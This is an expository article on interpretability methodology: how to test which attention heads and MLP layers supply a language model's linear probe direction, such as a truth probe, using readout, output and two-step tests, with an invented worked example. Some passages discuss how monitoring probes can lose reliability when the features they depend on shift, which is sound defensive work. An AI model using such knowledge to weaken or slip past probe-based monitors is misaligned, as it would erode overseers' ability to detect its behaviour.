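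The researcher gets the frozen column by removing the component, overwriting the output of every later component with its value from the normal run, and keeping the normalisation fixed. Only the run that leaves later components free to change can contradict a direct attribution.

Both measures should also be continuous, because a count of flipped answers or a probe's accuracy can miss changes that don't cross a threshold.

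Even a well-matched removal can miss two heads that do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a researcher can find both by starting from a corrupted prompt, on which neither head carries the signal, and restoring one head at a time from the normal run. If the answer needs both heads, restoring only one is not enough, but removing either one will show that it matters. Running both tests, and recording the readout and the output each time, guards against mistaking a backup for a component that doesn't matter.

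## Which measure supports which claim

A researcher who has recorded each component's effect on both the probe and the model's output still has to decide which effect tests the attribution. There are good arguments for using the probe's readout, the output, or a two-step test that uses both. Each argument concerns a different claim, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### The argument for testing the readout

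1. An attribution of a probe direction is a claim about which components write the signal that the probe reads along w.
2. A test of a claim should measure the quantity that the claim is about.
3. That quantity is the readout, w · h.

The readout effect is therefore the right test, and measuring the output instead could lead a researcher to reject a correct attribution. In the bracket transformers, for example, the choice of closing bracket didn't depend on the depth direction, so it can't show whether a list of the components that write depth is correct.

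One objection to a readout test is that a direct attribution is almost sure to pass it. The attribution can fail if the test lets the components between the ablation and the probe respond to the ablation.

Passing this harder test still leaves some doubt, because removing a component such as the first MLP layer could disturb almost any probe. A second probe for something unrelated, such as sentence length, would be a useful control here, as it would have been in SCIURus.

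A deeper objection is that w depends on how the researcher found it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three ways to find a concept's direction. A researcher can compare activations on labelled inputs, search for a direction that produces the desired outputs, or let an unsupervised method find features and then work out what they correspond to. These methods may give different directions, and even with one kind of probe, changing the regularisation can replace most of the top features. So there may be no single correct list of the components that write "the concept".

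A component's effect on the probe can support a claim about the probe's particular direction w, even if other directions for the same concept would give different attributions. Someone who runs that probe as a monitor only needs attributions for w. For a claim about the concept itself, a researcher can fit several probes by different methods and keep only the components that rank high for all of them.

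Agreement between probes is useful evidence, but they could all be wrong in the same way. If the true statements in the training data mention better-known places than the false ones, every probe may detect familiarity instead of truth. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a related problem in brain imaging. In a simulation, a decoder recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Binary and decimal map systematically onto each other, so successful decoding doesn't show which one a system uses.

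### The argument for testing the output

1. Researchers attribute a concept direction in order to explain what the model does.
2. A component explains a behaviour only if changing the component would change the behaviour.
3. Some components change the readout when removed but leave the output as it was.

A readout test can't distinguish components that explain some of the behaviour from components that explain none of it, so the researcher should measure the effect on the model's output.

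The first premise isn't true of every attribution, because how a network computes a variable is a question in its own right. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls generally makes no difference to solving the maze, but a neuroscientist could still study how the rat's brain registers texture. A defender of the output test can accept this, as long as nobody presents the result as an explanation of how the rat finds food.

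A second objection is that a component with no effect on the tested outputs may affect others. In the rat example, Baker and colleagues point out that wall texture becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out of the maze. An experiment that measured only how well the rat found its way through would miss this. The argument therefore supports a conclusion only about the behaviour the researcher measured, which is much weaker than saying that the component explains nothing the model does.

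The second premise can also fail, because a backup head can hide the contribution of the head that normally supplies the answer.

Using an output test alone is also a problem, because an attribution of truth could then rank a head highly even if it only prepares the format of the answer.

### Does information that nothing uses count as a representation?

Researchers often summarise an attribution by saying that certain heads "represent" a concept. Whether the readout is enough to support this claim depends on what "represent" means, which philosophers and neuroscientists have debated.

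Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if information can be decoded from patterns of brain activity, that is "strong evidence about what information those patterns represent". Their working definition of a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a functional role in the system based on that information. Decoding tests whether a state carries information, but not whether it plays that role.

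Most cells in the visual region V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one brain-imaging study, a classifier identified motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and only 65 percent from V5/MT+, so ranking the regions by decoding accuracy would put them in the wrong order. Decoding can also miss information. Single-neuron recordings show that cells in one part of the macaque brain strongly encode the identity of a face, but classifiers couldn't decode face identity from brain scans.

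Some of these mismatches arise because the scanner averages over many neurons. Those don't apply to language models, whose activations researchers can read exactly. But Ritchie and colleagues give a more general explanation that does apply. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because a classifier will use anything that separates the classes, whether or not the brain uses it.

Ritchie and colleagues also argue that it isn't enough for decoded information to predict behaviour, because a region can carry information that only correlates with the information the brain uses. They propose looking for a psychologically plausible link between the layout of the activity patterns and behaviour. In two studies, for example, people responded faster when their brain activity was further from the classifier's boundary. Ritchie and colleagues don't consider such results sufficient on their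 own. This evidence is correlational, whereas researchers studying a language model can change the activation directly and rerun the model.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds a definition around such interventions. Suppose a model performs a task D, and h(D) is the set of activations it produces on the task's inputs. For h(D) to represent a property Z, Harding proposes three criteria:

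- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to misrepresent Z.

Harding describes these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and gives a test for each. The activations meet the Information criterion if a probe can predict Z from them well enough on held-out data.

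To test for Use, the researcher changes the activation so that probes for Z become less certain but probes for other properties stay nearly unchanged. The model's performance must then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" initially gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the intervention removes information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50 percent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, its output has changed, but the change doesn't show that the model was using that information. This requirement would rule out the head that only prepares the answer's format.

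The intervention has to make every plausible probe for Z less certain. Harding requires this because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so each probe is only a stand-in for them. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample. The requirement makes Use a claim about the concept rather than about a single direction. If an activation carries a label in two coordinates, projecting out one leaves a probe on the other just as certain, so the intervention doesn't meet the requirement and a null result wouldn't count against Use.

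Projection can fail Harding's condition even with a single probe. Suppose a probe classifies readouts above 2 as "true" and an activation has a readout of 4. Projecting out w sets the readout to 0, which is as far below the threshold as 4 is above it. The probe then classifies the statement as false with the same confidence it previously had in "true", so the projection has replaced the information instead of removing it. Setting the readout to 2 would make both labels equally likely under the probe.

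The test for Misrepresentation starts from an error in the model's output. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suggests this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the result supports the explanation. Harding's tests for Use and Misrepresentation each need both measures, because the researcher uses probes to check what the intervention changed and the output to check whether the change mattered.

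*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the account less general. In the bracket transformers, for example, the depth direction might fail the Use criterion for choosing a closing bracket but meet it for predicting when a string can end, so there would be no single answer to whether the model represents depth. The paper also rejects the Misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success. Baker and colleagues give the example of an animal that benefits from registering predators too often, because fleeing when there is no predator does less harm than failing to flee from a real one.

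Others are content to let the word have several meanings. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes patterns of activity that vary with something of interest from things that play a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Cao is also one of the seven researchers behind *Use and usability*, which sorts the literature into three levels:

1. A state represents whatever it carries information about. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.
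2. The information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format that the system could use. Linear decoding is a standard test of format.
3. The system must actually use it.

Baker and colleagues think each level suits different research, so they don't treat the higher levels as more correct. They write that whether a useful, usable but unused state counts as a representation "may again depend on who you ask".

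Researchers can largely judge attributions without settling this question, as long as they say which meaning of "representation" they intend. A readout test can support the claim that certain heads supply a representation of truth at the first level. It can also support the claim at the second level if linear decoding is the standard for a usable format. Anyone who follows Harding or Ritchie and colleagues also needs evidence from the model's output.

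### The argument for a two-step test

1. For a component to influence an answer by way of the concept direction, it must change the readout, and that change in the readout must change the answer.
2. The readout effect tests only whether the component changes the readout, while the output effect may come from any route.
3. Swapping the coordinate along w tests whether the readout affects the answer. Moving the activation along w by the component's own contribution, w · Δh, tests how much of that effect the component accounts for.

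The researcher should therefore show first that the model uses w, then rank the components by their effect through it.

The second step matters when effects are averaged over inputs, because it can change the order of the components. On any one input, this ranking is the same as the readout ranking, or its reverse, as long as the changes are small. But suppose the output responds to w on one question (g · w = 1) and not on another (g · w = 0). Head A changes the readout by 1 on the first question and 3 on the second, while head B changes it by 2 and 1. A has the larger average effect on the readout, 2 compared with 1.5, but B has the larger average effect through the direction, 1 compared with 0.5, because most of A's effect on the readout is on the second question, where the output doesn't respond to w.

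The main objection is that a finding about the whole direction may not hold for each component aligned with it. Tiwari and colleagues found that deleting the whole truth direction flipped more than twice as many answers as removing the 16 features best aligned with it. A researcher who showed that the model used the direction and then relied on alignment to judge those features would have overestimated their effect on the model's answers.

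That result is a good reason to do the second step, but not a reason to reject the test, which ranks components by a measured effect rather than by alignment.

The objection is stronger when components matter only together. Suppose four heads each contribute 1 to a readout of 4, and the model answers "True" whenever the readout is above 1.5. Deleting the direction sets the readout to zero and changes the answer. Removing any one head leaves a readout of 3, so each head has zero effect on the answer even though the model uses the direction. Removing three heads leaves a readout of 1 and changes the answer. A two-step test should therefore include groups of components, especially if the individual effects are much too small to account for the effect of the whole direction.

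The test also leaves out the part of a component's output that lies off the direction. This is right for a claim about how the concept influences the answer, but it makes the test a poor predictor of what removing the whole component will do, since the rest of its output may cancel the effect of the part along the direction.

### Choosing a test for each claim

| Claim | Test that supports it | What the test leaves open |
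|---|---|---|
| These components compute the concept or supply the probe's signal | Readout effect with intervening components free to respond, repeated with several probes and an unrelated one | Whether the model uses the signal |
| The concept direction affects this behaviour, and these components contribute through it | Swap along w compared with random directions, then each component's or group's effect through w | What happens if someone removes the component entirely |
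| Editing this component will change the behaviour | The planned edit, measured on the target behaviour and on unrelated ones | Whether the edit works through the concept |
| A monitoring probe depends on this component | Readout effect on the deployed probe, including changes in its verdicts | Whether the model's answers depend on the component |

The component that writes a concept along w may not be the one that computes it. Suppose an MLP in layer 8 computes whether a statement is true at its full stop, and a head in layer 14 copies the result to the final token, where the probe is. A direct attribution credits the head, although it only moved the information. The readout effect with intervening components free to respond should detect both components. To tell them apart, the researcher can put probes at the full stop before and after layer 8. If truth becomes readable only after that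 layer, and removing the MLP's output prevents this, the MLP is the better candidate for the computation. An earlier layer may still have held the same information in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

For editing, an attribution mainly helps in deciding what to try. In the steering experiments, neither probe accuracy nor knockouts reliably identified the best heads to steer, so the test should be as close as possible to the planned edit.

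The operator of a monitor needs to know which features affect the probe, even if they have less effect on the model's answers. The features that Tiwari and colleagues chose only for alignment with the probe moved its readout more than the shared features did, but flipped fewer answers. If further training weakened such features, the probe could become less reliable while the model's answers changed relatively little, so an operator who watched only the answers might not notice.

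The risk to a monitor depends on how close its readouts are to the threshold, as well as on how far they shift. A shift of one unit changes no verdicts if every readout is ten units from the threshold, but it could change many if most are within half a unit. The operator should therefore also count how many verdicts change, especially how many dangerous inputs the probe now misses.

### One head from start to finish

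The model and results in the following example are invented. The model answers "True" or "False" to factual statements, and a truth probe reads the final token at layer 20. The researcher has 500 pairs of statements, each with a true and a false version, and M is again the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".

| Invented averages | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Probe readout | 6 | 2 |
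| M | 3 | −3 |

The probe classifies any readout above 4 as true. To find out what a head in layer 14 does, the researcher runs the model on each true statement but replaces the head's output at the final token with its output on that statement's false version.

The researcher begins with the direct attribution. The head's own contribution to the readout is 1.2 lower on false statements than on true ones, which is 30 percent of the gap of 4 between the two averages. The researcher may conclude that the head writes this much of the difference along w, but this is arithmetic on the head's output and doesn't yet test anything.

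Replacing the head's output and letting the later layers respond lowers the readout by 0.9, compared with an average of 0.05 for random heads in the same layer. The probe's reading therefore depends on the head, although the components between the head and the probe account for 0.3 of the loss. The fall is 22.5 percent of the gap for this probe, 20 and 25 percent for two probes fitted by other methods, and 1 percent for a probe that reads sentence length, so the result is not specific to one probe or a sign of general damage. This is enough to claim that the head supplies part of the truth signal, but not that the model uses that signal.

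To test whether the model uses w, the researcher leaves the head alone and replaces the activation's coordinate along w on each true statement with the coordinate from its false version. The readout falls by 4 and M falls by 2.4. Moving the activation the same distance along random directions changes M by 0.1 on average, and copying the whole activation from the false version lowers M by 4.8. Intervening along a direction for a related concept, whether a statement sounds familiar, changes M by only 0.3. The researcher can conclude that the model uses w on these statements and that the effect is more specific to truth than to familiarity. The results don't show that the model needs the concept at this layer, because the researcher hasn't erased it and refitted the probe.

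Researchers should also check that the model still gives sensible answers. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted flipped answers only if the model still responded with "True" or "False". They also measured how much removing the shared features changed the model's next-token predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.11 nats. They took this as a sign that removing the features hadn't caused wholesale disruption.

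If the swap had changed M no more than random directions did, the researcher would have no evidence that the head affects the answer through w, but the conclusions about the readout would still hold.

The researcher then measures how much of the head's influence goes through w. They shift the original activation along w by −0.9, the same change that replacing the head caused, and M falls by 0.5. The head therefore contributes to the model's answer through the truth direction, although this drop is only about a twelfth of the gap of 6 in M between true and false statements.

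However, when they replace the head's output and run the whole model, M falls by only 0.2. They replaced the output only at the final token, so the replacement can affect M only through that token's activation at layer 20. The missing 0.3 should therefore come from directions other than w. To check, they apply only the part of the change at right angles to w, and M rises by 0.3. The part of the head's output along w therefore supports the right answer, and the rest partly cancels that effect.

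The head is a poor choice for editing because replacing its output flips 1 percent of the model's answers, compared with 0.8 percent for random heads. Removing or amplifying the head might do more, but the researcher would have to test those edits separately.

The model's answers hardly depend on the head, but the probe is much more sensitive to it. When the researcher replaces the head's output on the false statements with its output on the true ones, the average readout rises from 2 to 2.9. If the readouts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the share of false statements that the probe classifies as true rises from about 2 percent to 14 percent. Anyone who relies on the probe to catch false statements would therefore need to retest it after a change to this head.
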